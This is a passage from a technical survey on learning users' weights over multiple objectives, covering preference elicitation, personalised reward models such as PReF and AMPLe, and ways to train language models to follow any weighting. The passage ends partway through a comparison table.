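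The algorithm next needs a set of basis policies whose reward vectors are independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. Routes A, B and D meet this condition. Because the best policies for each objective don't always meet it, the algorithm looks for each new policy in a direction that the earlier ones don't cover. This search doesn't involve the user, so the company can reuse the results for other customers.

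A plain comparison shows that the user prefers route B to route A, but not by how much. To find the ratio of A's value to B's, the algorithm asks the user to choose between route A and a lottery in which the robot takes route B with probability α and otherwise does nothing. Doing nothing scores zero on every objective, so the lottery is worth 0.81α to this user. The algorithm raises α if the user prefers route A and lowers it if the user prefers the lottery, halving the remaining range each time. It stops when the user has no preference between the two, which happens near α = 0.23/0.81, or 0.28. The same procedure gives 0.68 for D.

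The two ratios provide two equations:

w·A = 0.28 (w·B)

w·D = 0.68 (w·B)

The ratios and the requirement that the weights sum to one determine all three weights. If the ratios are exact, the weights are (0, 0.3, 0.7). Halving the range from 0 to 1 seven times reduces its width to less than 0.01, so the quiet user would answer about 16 questions.

In general, the number of questions is O(k log(k/ε)), where k is the number of objectives, so it grows only slightly faster than k. There is little room for improvement, because Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, prove that any method that learns linear weights to within ε needs at least on the order of k log(1/ε) comparisons. They also show that without the linear assumption, finding the best outcome for even two users could take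 an amount of information that grows exponentially with k, even if improving an objective never makes things worse for either user.

The lotteries may be harder to use with real people. The quiet user would have to compare route A with a lottery that has a 28% chance of route B and a 72% chance that the robot doesn't move. The zero score for doing nothing is also questionable for this robot, since staying still is the safest thing it can do. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a "do nothing" option requires knowledge of the application.

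A policy is hard to judge from a list of rules, so they also propose showing the user at most k + 1 trajectories, each with a probability. For example, driving to the airport might take 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours the other time, when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. Weighted by their probabilities, the trajectories have exactly the same averages as the policy. A random sample of trajectories could easily miss rare events. If crashes are very rare, a user who cares only about safety might see no crash in the samples from either of two policies and have no reason to prefer the safer one.

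Even without noise, the method can put all the weight on one objective if the basis policies are badly chosen. Shao and colleagues give an example in which the benchmark scores (1, 0, …, 0), and each of the other policies scores the same except for an amount on one further objective so small that the policy is worth only ε more to the user. The user therefore calls every pair indistinguishable, and the algorithm sets every ratio to 1. Solving the equations then gives the extra amounts no value, so the estimated weights are (1, 0, …, 0) whatever the true weights are.

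The algorithm reduces this risk by picking basis policies that differ as much as possible in each new direction. If the available policies barely differ on an objective, its weight remains poorly known. Shao and colleagues can still guarantee nearly optimal behaviour, because a wrong weight does little harm when every policy scores about the same on that objective. But the guarantee covers only the environment in which the user answered. For example, a safety weight learned in an empty flat could be almost arbitrary, and the error would start to matter once the owner bought furniture. The guarantee also improves slowly as users become more discerning. The bound on the loss shrinks with the cube root of ε, so a threshold a thousand times smaller makes the bound only ten times smaller.

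### Choosing the next question

A question with two possible answers can provide at most one bit of information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out, and most questions provide less. Many systems therefore choose the question with the largest expected information gain, which *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) writes in a form equivalent to

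gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The formula takes the program's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the weights, averaged over all plausible weights. The result is how much the answer is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty about the weights.

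Suppose the program starts from a uniform prior and considers asking about routes A and B. A perfectly consistent user would pick A for 31% of the possible weight vectors, so the entropy of the answer is 0.89 bits. The weights fully determine this user's answer, so the expected information gain is also 0.89 bits. For a user as noisy as the one in the original Bradley–Terry example, the entropy of the answer is 0.997 bits, but 0.984 bits would remain even if the program knew the weights, so the gain is only 0.013 bits. Most of the uncertainty in that user's answer comes from noise, which is another reason a few noisy comparisons provide so little information about the weights.

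The subtraction steers the program away from questions that people would answer at random. An older rule, volume removal, picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate weights. According to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, this rule can end up comparing a trajectory with itself, in which case the answer is random and contains no information. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) adopts information gain because it had consistently outperformed volume removal in earlier tests. It also notes the drawback that questions have to be asked one at a time, since each depends on all the previous answers.

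*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes information gain as the state of the art but argues that reducing uncertainty about the weights may be the wrong goal. For example, if a robot can take only route A or route B and has learned that the user gives speed no weight, B is best however the user divides the remaining weight between exploration and safety. Further questions about that division would provide information without changing what the robot does. Merker and colleagues use information gain more narrowly, to choose questions about objectives that a person's teaching left unresolved.

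Options a user would like can reveal less about the user's weights than options they would not. Cao, Shi and Shroff (2025), in *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms Under Preference-Centric Customization*, infer weights from ratings, such as a hotel guest's scores for price, location and the hotel overall. They assume that a guest's weights vary from one stay to the next. The overall rating multiplies these varying weights by the hotel's scores, so better hotels get noisier overall ratings. In a simulated example with average weights of (0.5, 0.5), 80 ratings of an option scoring 0.2 on both objectives gave an estimate of (0.44, 0.57), while 80 ratings of one scoring 0.8 on both gave (0.23, 0.77). A system that always recommends the option it currently ranks highest may therefore learn the user's weights more slowly. Cao and colleagues reduce the influence of high-scoring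 options on the estimate and sometimes recommend an option partly for what its rating would reveal.

### Finding weights for language-model answers

Oh and colleagues apply these ideas to chatbots in a method called AMPLe (Active Multi-dimensional Preference Learning). Separate reward functions score each answer on qualities such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. AMPLe infers the user's weights for these qualities from their comparisons of pairs of answers, then passes the weights to a language model that can follow any weighting.

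AMPLe replaces the logistic curve with a step. It multiplies the probability of every weight vector that agrees with the user's answer by 1 − γ and that of every other vector by γ, where γ is a number below one half. Vectors that agree strongly gain no more than those that agree weakly, so the pull towards corners disappears. For example, if γ is 0.1 and the vectors that favour A over B have a combined probability of 31%, that probability rises to 80% when the user chooses A. Vectors that favour B become less likely but can recover if later answers support them, so one mistake doesn't permanently rule out the user's true weights.

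AMPLe asks users to compare pairs of answers where it considers either choice about equally likely. This resembles volume removal, but it also maximizes information gain, because AMPLe's model assumes that users make mistakes equally often on every question, which makes the amount subtracted in the information-gain formula constant. AMPLe also discards pairs with identical scores, so it never asks the useless question of comparing a trajectory with itself.

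Oh and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on simulated users. The table shows results for a summarisation task with three objectives, with roughly a fifth of the users' answers wrong. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the summaries rank differently under the inferred weights than under the true weights.

| Questions | Update | After 10 answers | After 20 | After 100 |
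|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Logistic | 14.1 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Chosen | Logistic | 24.3 | 25.7 | 6.4 |
| Random | Step | 21.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Chosen | Step (AMPLe) | 8.7 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

With random questions and the logistic update, 90 additional answers barely helped, as expected if the estimate were stuck near a corner. After ten answers, using either the step update or chosen questions alone made the predictions worse than using neither, while using both made them better. In a separate test with a chatbot, simulated users preferred replies based on AMPLe's weights after ten answers to those from the step update with random questions 76% of the time, and to those from the logistic update with chosen questions 84% of the time.

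The main tests were favourable to AMPLe because Oh and colleagues picked true weights in a region where many of the available questions could distinguish between nearby vectors, although AMPLe also did best when they varied the weights widely. Their proof that the estimate improves requires γ to be larger than the user's highest error rate on any question. The simulated users had fixed, linear weights, so the tests can't show how often real people's choices fit that description.

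### How well the weights predict real choices

Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people to compare outcomes of a heart transplant system on six objectives, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. In a typical question, one outcome had about 700 fewer deaths a year among people on the waiting list but 55 fewer transplants for poorer patients, and the outcomes also differed on the other four objectives. Participants could also answer "too close to call".

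The program keeps track of the set of weights that fit the user's answers so far and picks questions that split this set through the middle. If it hasn't reached the target precision after 30 questions, it switches to a second procedure that is certain to finish. In simulations with six objectives, random questions failed to reach the target precision within 250 comparisons, while the first procedure, run without the 30-question limit, needed at most about 50. Real participants needed 40 comparisons on average, ranging from 17 to 74.

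Each participant then answered ten more questions. The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers correctly, or 80% excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. This is well above guessing, but far below what one might expect from the program's target of finding the weights to within 0.05. That precision depends on the answers reflecting fixed weights and containing little noise. Most of the errors were on close calls. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when a prediction also counted as correct if the two options differed by no more than 0.1 in estimated value.

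A more flexible description of people's preferences might have predicted the remaining answers. Thirteen participants had explained their choices in writing, so Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the participants' earlier answers to three language models. The best result was 79.2% of answers predicted correctly, compared with 82.3% for the linear weights on the same people. The difference is only four answers out of 130, but the comparison provides no evidence that the linear assumption was the main source of error.

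Forty questions may be too many for an everyday product. Participants who gave up did so after about eight questions on average, and the results exclude them.

### What the answers leave undetermined

Asking the same question repeatedly reveals only one fact about the weights. If the quiet user compared routes A and B a thousand times, the answers would show only that B is worth 0.58 more than A. Weights of (0, 0.3, 0.7) fit this result, but so do (0.09, 0, 0.91), which describe someone who doesn't care about exploration. Because the three weights sum to one, any two determine the third, so the program needs at least two questions whose differences are independent.

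Even many different questions can leave some weights undetermined if the options always match on one objective or if two objectives always change together. For example, when faster routes are also safer by the same amount in every pair, the answers determine only the total weight on speed and safety, so the user might care about either one or both. The overlap between speed and safety in the navigation robot example is a milder version of this problem.

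Such gaps don't show up in a maximum likelihood estimate. If two routes are equally safe and the user picks the faster one, the estimate puts all the weight on speed and none on safety, as the proof above shows. The choice gives no information about safety, but the output is the same as for a user who doesn't care about it. If the user instead picks a route that is slower, explores less and is equally safe, the largest number in d is the zero for safety, so safety gets all the weight. A more likely explanation is that the user made a mistake or cared about something the scores don't cover.

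A forced choice also fails to distinguish the torn parent with a waiting taxi from someone who doesn't mind which route the robot takes. Zilberstein and colleagues' third button, "too close to call", doesn't either, because a participant torn between more lives saved and fairer access would presumably press it, just as an indifferent one would. Their program takes that answer to mean that the two outcomes have equal value.

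### Allowing people to say that they cannot compare

The four answers that Drago and colleagues allow separate the two cases, because "no difference" and "cannot compare" are distinct. The researchers argue that in a reasonable model of these answers, if one option is vastly better on every objective, the most likely answer should be a preference for it. If the options are equal on every objective, the most likely answer should be "no difference". If each option is vastly better than the other on at least one objective, it should be "cannot compare".

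Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First option | S/2 |
| Second option | −S/2 |
| No difference | α |
| Cannot compare | γD + β |

S is the sum of the differences between the two options across all objectives. D measures how spread out the differences are around their average, γ is the person's sensitivity to conflict, and α and β are general tendencies to give the last two answers. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. It has no separate weights because each difference already reflects how much the person cares about that objective. With a single objective and only the first two answers allowed, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

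Suppose a person's differences between A and B are ten times those in the original table: 6 for speed, −3 for exploration and −7 for safety. S is then −4 and D is about 9.4. With γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0, this person answers "cannot compare" 92% of the time, B 6%, "no difference" 2% and A 0.1%. The ordinary model allows only A or B as answers, and it would predict B 98% of the time.

The extra answer makes the model harder to fit. Programs usually fit such models by minimising a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a search that keeps moving downhill reaches the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their three requirements can have a convex loss for all four answers.

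The proof considers pairs in which the first option is better by x on one objective and worse by x on another, where x can be any real number. When x is very large in either direction, "cannot compare" must be the most likely of the four answers, so its probability settles at more than a quarter and its loss levels off. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so "cannot compare" has the same probability p for every x, including x = 0, where the options are equal. "No difference" must be more likely than "cannot compare" there, so p must be below one half.

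The probability of "no difference" must approach zero at the extremes. If it approached a positive value, convexity would make it at least as high there as in the middle. It would then exceed p, and "cannot compare" would no longer be the most likely answer. The two preferences must therefore share the remaining 1 − p at each extreme. Neither can be as large as p, so each is larger than 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses therefore also level off at both ends, so their probabilities are constant too. Since three of the four probabilities are constant, the fourth must be as well. The probability of "no difference" is then zero everywhere, even between two equal options, where it was supposed to be the most likely answer.

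Without a convex loss, a search can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error by the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the person gives more answers, but the other doesn't, because it is proportional to how often the person says "cannot compare". This is a worst-case limit, so the actual error may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weakest for the people who use that answer most. For two objectives, the researchers provide a procedure that finds the best overall fit by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they have no efficient equivalent for three or more.

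With two objectives, a perfect fit determines the person's scores, except for which objective is which and how strongly the scores conflict. With three or more, it doesn't determine the individual scores, because the model depends only on S and D. For example, differences of (0.6, −0.3, −0.7) and (0.64, −0.52, −0.52) would produce the same four probabilities, although the second person sees a much smaller safety gap between the routes. A program that trains policies on the recovered scores is guaranteed to produce policies on the person's true Pareto front only if it weights the objectives fairly evenly, and even then it may miss parts of that front.

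Much of this ambiguity arises because Drago and colleagues treat the objectives' scores, as well as the weights, as unknown. When designers have already defined speed, exploration and safety and only the weights are missing, the model recovers the user's weighted sum, and sufficiently varied questions determine the weights. Ordinary comparisons can also determine them, so when the objectives are known, the fourth answer is more useful as a warning than as a way to measure weights. It identifies the choices where a robot should ask the user again or leave the decision to them.

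The full model would also be a poor fit for systems with many objectives, such as the navigation robot, which has five. With four or more objectives, Drago and colleagues' requirements make γ so high that the model can give "cannot compare" a higher probability than a preference, even when one option is better on one objective and equal on all the others.

It is also unclear what people will mean by "cannot compare". Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people postponed decisions more often when the options conflicted, but also one in which they did so when the options were similarly attractive. Some users may press the button because the question is unclear, which the model would treat as a conflict between objectives. A designer could record "cannot compare" separately and fit the weights to the remaining answers with an ordinary convex loss. This would lose some information about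 the conflict but keep torn users' arbitrary choices out of the estimate. Drago and colleagues illustrate their model only in a small simulated grid world, so there is no evidence yet that the harder estimation is worthwhile with real people.

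## Learning the objectives themselves from many users' choices

Designers can fairly easily list what matters in a robot that searches houses, but chatbot answers differ in length, tone, caution, humour and much else, so designers can't be sure they have thought of everything their users disagree about. A company can instead collect many people's choices between answers and look for objectives that explain why people choose differently. To do this, it has to record who made each choice.

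### What pooling does to a minority

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who made the choice. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. These customers would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

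The values below are invented to show how this happens.

| Advice | Value to a well-off student (80% of users) | Value to a poor student (20%) | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Pell Grants | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |

Grant information has the highest average value but wins the fewest comparisons. The last column is essentially the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to everyone's choices ranks the options in this order if data are unlimited and every pair comes up equally often. This happens because, at the best fit, each option's predicted share of wins matches its actual share, apart from the effect of a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. The predicted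 share rises with the score, so an option with more wins gets a higher score.

Each choice therefore counts as one vote, however much is at stake. If grant information were worth only 3.5 to a poor student, its average value would drop to 1.5, the lowest of the three, yet every student would choose as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Pooling gets the order right in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option.

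As a partial remedy, they estimate a range of values for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign of disagreement. They tried this on a dataset in which some people had judged chatbot answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness judgements and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when they mixed the two. A cautious system can then rate each answer by the bottom of its range. In one version of the method, this cut the share of trick prompts for which the model preferred a harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But the range doesn't show which users like an answer.

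Adding personal weights to a finished pooled model doesn't seem to help either. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a pooled reward model and then refitted its last layer to each new user. The refitted model predicted simulated users' choices about as well as the original. A model trained from the start on choices labelled by user got about 70% right after ten examples from a new user. The pooled model had apparently not kept the distinctions needed to fit individual users.

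### Splitting a table of choices into objectives and weights

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the objectives and the weights together, in a method called PReF. They write user i's reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) lists the answer's scores on J base reward functions and λᵢ is the user's weight vector. These weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one, so a user can dislike a quality. The choice model is still Bradley–Terry, but now both λ and φ are unknown.

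Learning the objectives starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each comparison. In this invented example, + means the user chose the first answer and − means the user chose the second.

| | Short or long? | Short or long? | Formal or casual? | Formal or casual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | + | + | + | + |
| Ben | + | + | − | − |
| Carla | − | − | + | + |
| Dan | − | − | − | − |

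The program isn't given the column headings, but it can find the structure behind them. Two numbers per user and two per comparison reproduce the whole table. For example, if Ben's weights are (1, −1) and the score differences are (1, 0) for the first two comparisons and (0, 1) for the last two, multiplying and adding gives +1 on the first two and −1 on the last two, which matches his row. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, finds the weights and score differences that most closely reproduce the table for any chosen number of components.

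Real tables are noisy and mostly empty, so Shenfeld and colleagues use the decomposition only as a first guess. They then train a neural network to produce the comparison numbers from the text, which lets it score answers that nobody has compared. Finally, they adjust the network and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This step multiplies one set of unknowns by another, so it has many local optima. Starting it from random numbers instead of the decomposition made the results vary much more between training runs.

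The split is not unique. The program could replace shortness and formality with "short and formal" and "short and casual". Ann would then have weight only on the first and Ben only on the second, and every prediction would stay the same. More generally, any invertible matrix can transform the base functions without changing the predictions, as long as the weights are adjusted to compensate. Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which fixes the scale but still allows rotations like the one in this example.

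The method also works best when many people judge the same pairs of answers, which is rare. PRISM, a dataset of chatbot preferences from about 1,500 people around the world, has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate its participants, with 50 imitated users judging each pair. This produced about 110,000 choices and filled roughly 3% of the table. The resulting base functions reflect both GPT-4o's guesses about these people and whatever the people wrote themselves.

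### Placing a new user

For a new user, PReF keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only λ, by logistic regression. It picks each question so that the two responses differ in the direction that the user's earlier choices have constrained least. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that 10 to 20 are enough. A reward model trained only on one person's choices needed more than 500.

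The penalty on large weights prevents the extreme estimates that plain maximum likelihood gives after a few answers. But if the questions never vary a base function, any nonzero weight on it only adds to the penalty, so its estimated weight is zero, as if the user didn't care about it.

The researchers tested PReF on 28 volunteers but reported individual results for only 25. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The base functions came from GPT-4o playing 84 users, each with two traits such as "concise" and "humorous", drawn from seven pairs of opposites. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The program estimated the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. In the last 15, the volunteer unknowingly chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised one. To personalise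 an answer, the program had GPT-4o rewrite the default in various styles and picked the version that scored highest under the volunteer's weights.

Volunteers preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%), clearly more than half. Some of the advantage may come from the rewriting itself, since the default answers had no second draft. Shenfeld and colleagues do not report showing volunteers rewrites chosen for somebody else, which would have separated the effect of personalisation from that of rewriting. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that their small set of attributes may not have included anything the indifferent group wanted.

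### Other ways to represent a user

Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model uses the same formula as PReF but learns the base functions and weights without the initial decomposition.

In latent-variable models, one network turns a user's past choices into a list of numbers, and the reward network takes that list as an extra input. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, tested this on a simulated population with two kinds of user. The model predicted 75% of choices correctly without any information about the user, and 97% after seeing ten of their choices. The model doesn't need to be fitted separately to each new user, but the numbers can't be read directly as weights on objectives.

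Lee and colleagues also use weights and base functions, but they first represent each user as a region in a shared space of preferences. The region shrinks as the user makes more choices, so someone with three recorded choices gets a less precise estimate than someone with nineteen. The weights depend on how close the region lies to a set of reference points that all users share.

Ideal-point models, such as PAL, place each user at a point and reward answers for being close to it. These models suit a user who wants medium-length answers. In a weighted sum, a base function for length can only make longer answers always better or always worse, although a separate base function could learn to reward medium length.

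*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) meta-learns starting weights from which one small update on a new user's choices should give good predictions. By its update formula, a weight that the user's choices don't affect stays at its starting value, whereas PReF would set it to zero. The starting value is a better default for qualities that most people want, though it is still learned from other people's choices.

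The table shows the percentage of choices that several of these models predicted correctly for people who were not in the training data. The simulated users are the most diverse group that Lee and colleagues tested. VPL is a latent-variable model, and LoRe uses weights and base functions.

| Model | Simulated users, tested by Lee and colleagues | PRISM users, tested by Lee and colleagues | PRISM users, tested by Cai and colleagues |
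|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 90.5 | 60.2 | 64.2 |
| VPL | 86.9 | 58.8 | 64.0 |
| PAL | 89.3 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 59.7 | 63.1 |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 95.1 | 61.6 | – |
| Cai and colleagues' model | – | – | 65.2 |

On real people's choices, personalisation improves on the pooled reward's accuracy by at most a point or two, and several methods do worse than pooling. In Lee and colleagues' test on the same simulated dataset, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for users it had trained on but only 81.1% for new users, where PAL beat it by eight points. In Shenfeld and colleagues' own comparison, however, PReF scored 85 after 20 answers and PAL scored 61. Given such a large reversal, data and tuning may matter as much as how a model represents users.

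The averages may also hide users whose choices the models predict badly. Cai and colleagues give extra weight in training to users whose choices are hard to predict, but for the tenth of PRISM users it predicts worst, their model is still right only about 38% of the time, which is below chance. Some of this is probably sampling noise, because a model that was 65% accurate for every user would still average about 37% on the worst tenth if each user supplied ten test choices.

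### How many users, and how different

With a limited budget for collecting choices, a company can ask a few people many questions or many people a few. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a reward model's error on the training data and its error across the whole population. With m people giving n choices each, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for any one fixed model is at most

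(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V₁ is how much the model's error varies across one person's choices, averaged over people, and V₂ is how much its average error varies between people. Collecting more choices per person shrinks only the V₁ term. For example, suppose V₁ = 0.05, V₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With a hundred people making a hundred choices each, the bound is 0.043, and unlimited choices from the same people would lower it only to 0.042. With ten thousand people making one choice each, the bound is 0.007.

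By this measure, one choice per person is the best use of the budget, but the bound only covers how well the training error represents the true error, not how easily a program can find good base functions. If each person made only one choice, the program could fit every choice with a suitable personal weight, whatever the base functions were. It needs several choices from the same person to learn which preferences go together.

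The users also have to differ in the right ways. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a system that keeps learning from a fixed set of users while it serves them. Kang assumes, among other things, that each user's best answer is better than the next best by at least some minimum amount. Kang proves that the total value users lose to wrong recommendations stays bounded if their weight vectors span every direction of reward that could change some user's best answer. If they don't, the loss grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, for any learner in a broad class.

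If the learned base functions are wrong by some amount g(x, y), the predicted reward for user i is wrong by λᵢ · g(x, y). When that product is zero for every user, the mistake can't be detected from their choices. A simple way to rule this out is to include at least as many users with linearly independent weight vectors as there are base functions.

Strong disagreement alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the training data had included only Ann and Dan. They disagree on every comparison, but neither one's choices separate shortness from formality, so the program learns a single base function running from "short and formal" to "long and casual". Then Ben, who likes short, casual answers, signs up. His two pluses and two minuses on that function cancel, so his best-fitting weight is zero, and the program represents him as having no style preferences even though his answers were perfectly consistent.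 Asking him the same questions again wouldn't change this.

### Objectives that no training user revealed

Recruiting someone like Carla would solve Ben's problem, because the training choices would then separate the two qualities. A harder problem arises when an objective never affected any training user's choices.

Suppose a new user is blind and finds tables hard to follow with a screen reader, while nobody in the training data minded tables. This user's true reward is λ · φ(x, y) + μψ(x, y), where ψ scores how easy an answer is to read aloud and μ is large, but the system has learned only φ. If two answers differ only in whether they use a table, their learned scores are the same, and the model gives either choice a probability of σ(0) = 0.5 whatever λ is. A thousand such comparisons multiply the likelihood of every λ by the same 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, so the estimate of λ doesn't change. In practice,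 a network's scores for the two answers will rarely be exactly equal, but nothing in its training made the difference depend on tables.

If the questions also vary other things, the estimate can move in the wrong direction, as it would for the quiet user if the robot had no safety score. For example, if answers with tables also tend to be longer, the blind user's choices look like a preference for brevity, so the system gives this user short answers, some of which have tables.

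An objective that everybody shares doesn't disappear in this way. If all the training users disliked insults and some of the answers contained them, the network would learn to score insults low. The network fails to learn an objective when the training users don't care about it, or when the answers they compare never differ on it.

Rare objectives can also be lost, even in a method designed to distinguish between users. In singular value decomposition, the size of a component grows with the square root of the number of people who share the pattern. A preference that 1% of users hold would produce a component about a tenth as large as one that divides everyone, if both affected equally many comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues used six base functions on PRISM because accuracy barely improved beyond that, and they suggest discarding the components past the point where their sizes level out.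 But ignoring an objective that only 1% of users have would hardly change accuracy averaged over all users.

Latent-variable models are more flexible but have the same problem, since their networks learn only the distinctions that helped predict training users' choices. A system could look for users who answer repeated questions consistently but whose other choices remain hard to predict. That would be evidence that an objective is missing, but it wouldn't identify the objective. Once someone has identified it, it is fairly easy to add to a weighted sum. Barreto and colleagues point out that designers can add hand-written scores for qualities such as safety to the learned ones.

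### Whether users can check what the system learned

A readable list of the learned objectives would help users notice what is missing. A blind user who saw only length, formality and humour on the list could ask for layout to be added.

Researchers usually produce such lists with a language model. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest along each main direction of their base functions and asked how they differed. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to traits the researchers had built into the simulated users. But rotating the base functions leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so these labels describe one convenient set of directions among many. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks a reward model's internal activity into many features and has GPT-4o describe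 the texts that activate each one. GPT-4o described one feature as ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another as calculation, programming and mathematical reasoning.

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) checked whether such descriptions are accurate. They studied reward models made of several scoring components, with a router that sets how much each component counts for a given prompt. With ordinary training, the router used all the components almost equally. They then added terms to the training objective that favour using few components per prompt, using all of them across the full set of prompts, and keeping their judgements different. They tested both versions on prompts from four known categories, such as cooking and fiction. Of the prompts that relied most on a given component, 84.8% now belonged to its main category, up from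 60.8%. Accuracy in predicting the choices fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

The clearer components were also easier to adapt. After 50 examples of a new preference, such as one for humour, the modified model's average accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the ordinary version's rose by 9.6 points. Increasing the weight of a component associated with a quality also shifted the model's choices towards that quality.

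On ordinary preference data, where nobody knows the true categories, the descriptions were much less reliable. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge which prompts fitted each component's description, then compared these judgements with the component's actual weight. The correlation was 0.38, so the descriptions accounted for about 14% of the variation. For features from the sparse autoencoder method, the correlation was only 0.09.

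These descriptions also identify only the prompts on which a component matters, not the kind of answer it rewards. Two examples are "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" and "asks for advice, feedback, or discussion" on a personal or professional challenge. A user who found a high weight on the advice component would still not know whether the system had inferred a preference for sympathy or for bluntness. Five annotators rated the modified model's patterns as the most coherent, but they were judging groups of prompts, not weights that a system had inferred about them.

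## Training one language model to follow any weighting

Once a system has estimated a user's weights, it needs a policy that acts on them. The navigation robot took the weights as an extra input throughout its training. Researchers can train a language model the same way, but training is expensive, so they have also looked for ways to reuse existing models. Their tests usually cover two or three objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, with a separate reward model scoring each.

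### The options and what they cost

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each weighting, using the weighted sum as the reward. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, did this for eleven weightings of two objectives, which took about 102 GPU hours (hours of running one AI chip). A user whose weights fell between those eleven would have to use the nearest model or wait for another training run.

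*Rewarded soups* (2023) trains only one expert model per objective, all from the same starting model, and then takes a weighted average of the experts' parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). If a user weights helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, each merged parameter is 0.7 times the helpful expert's value plus 0.3 times the harmless expert's. Personalized Soups, by Jang and colleagues, merges separately trained models in a similar way.

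Merging takes little compute, but averaging parameters doesn't necessarily average behaviour. For example, if a model multiplies its two parameters, experts with parameters (1, 4) and (4, 1) both output 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), outputs 6.25. Starting the experts from the same model keeps them similar, which makes this kind of mismatch less likely. A variant called Bone Soups trains each expert on an uneven mixture of the objectives instead of a single one. Lee, Cho and Park found that its range of trade-offs collapsed for some mixtures, including the one its original paper recommended.

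Multi-objective decoding keeps the experts separate and mixes their predictions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that, for the first word of an answer, the harmless expert gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the helpful expert gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The method raises each probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results for each token and rescales them to sum to one. With equal weights, "Sure" gets a probability of 0.4, and with 0.8 of the weight on helpfulness it gets 0.66. Every expert has to run for every token, so each added objective means more computation per answer.

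Other methods train a single model that takes the user's preferences as input. Rewards-in-Context trains the model on answers labelled with the scores they received, then puts a target score for each objective in the prompt. Turning a user's weights into sensible targets requires knowing the range of each score. Panacea feeds the weights into the inner layers of the network. Lee, Cho and Park's MAESTRO writes the weights into the prompt as percentages.

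*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) skips training and adjusts an existing model's predictions as it generates text. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called PALM to build a small set of policies. For every weighting, at least one policy in the set works nearly as well as a policy made for that weighting.

| Method | To serve a new weighting | Models to keep | Training (GPU hours) |
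|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | Train another model | One per weighting | 101.94 for eleven |
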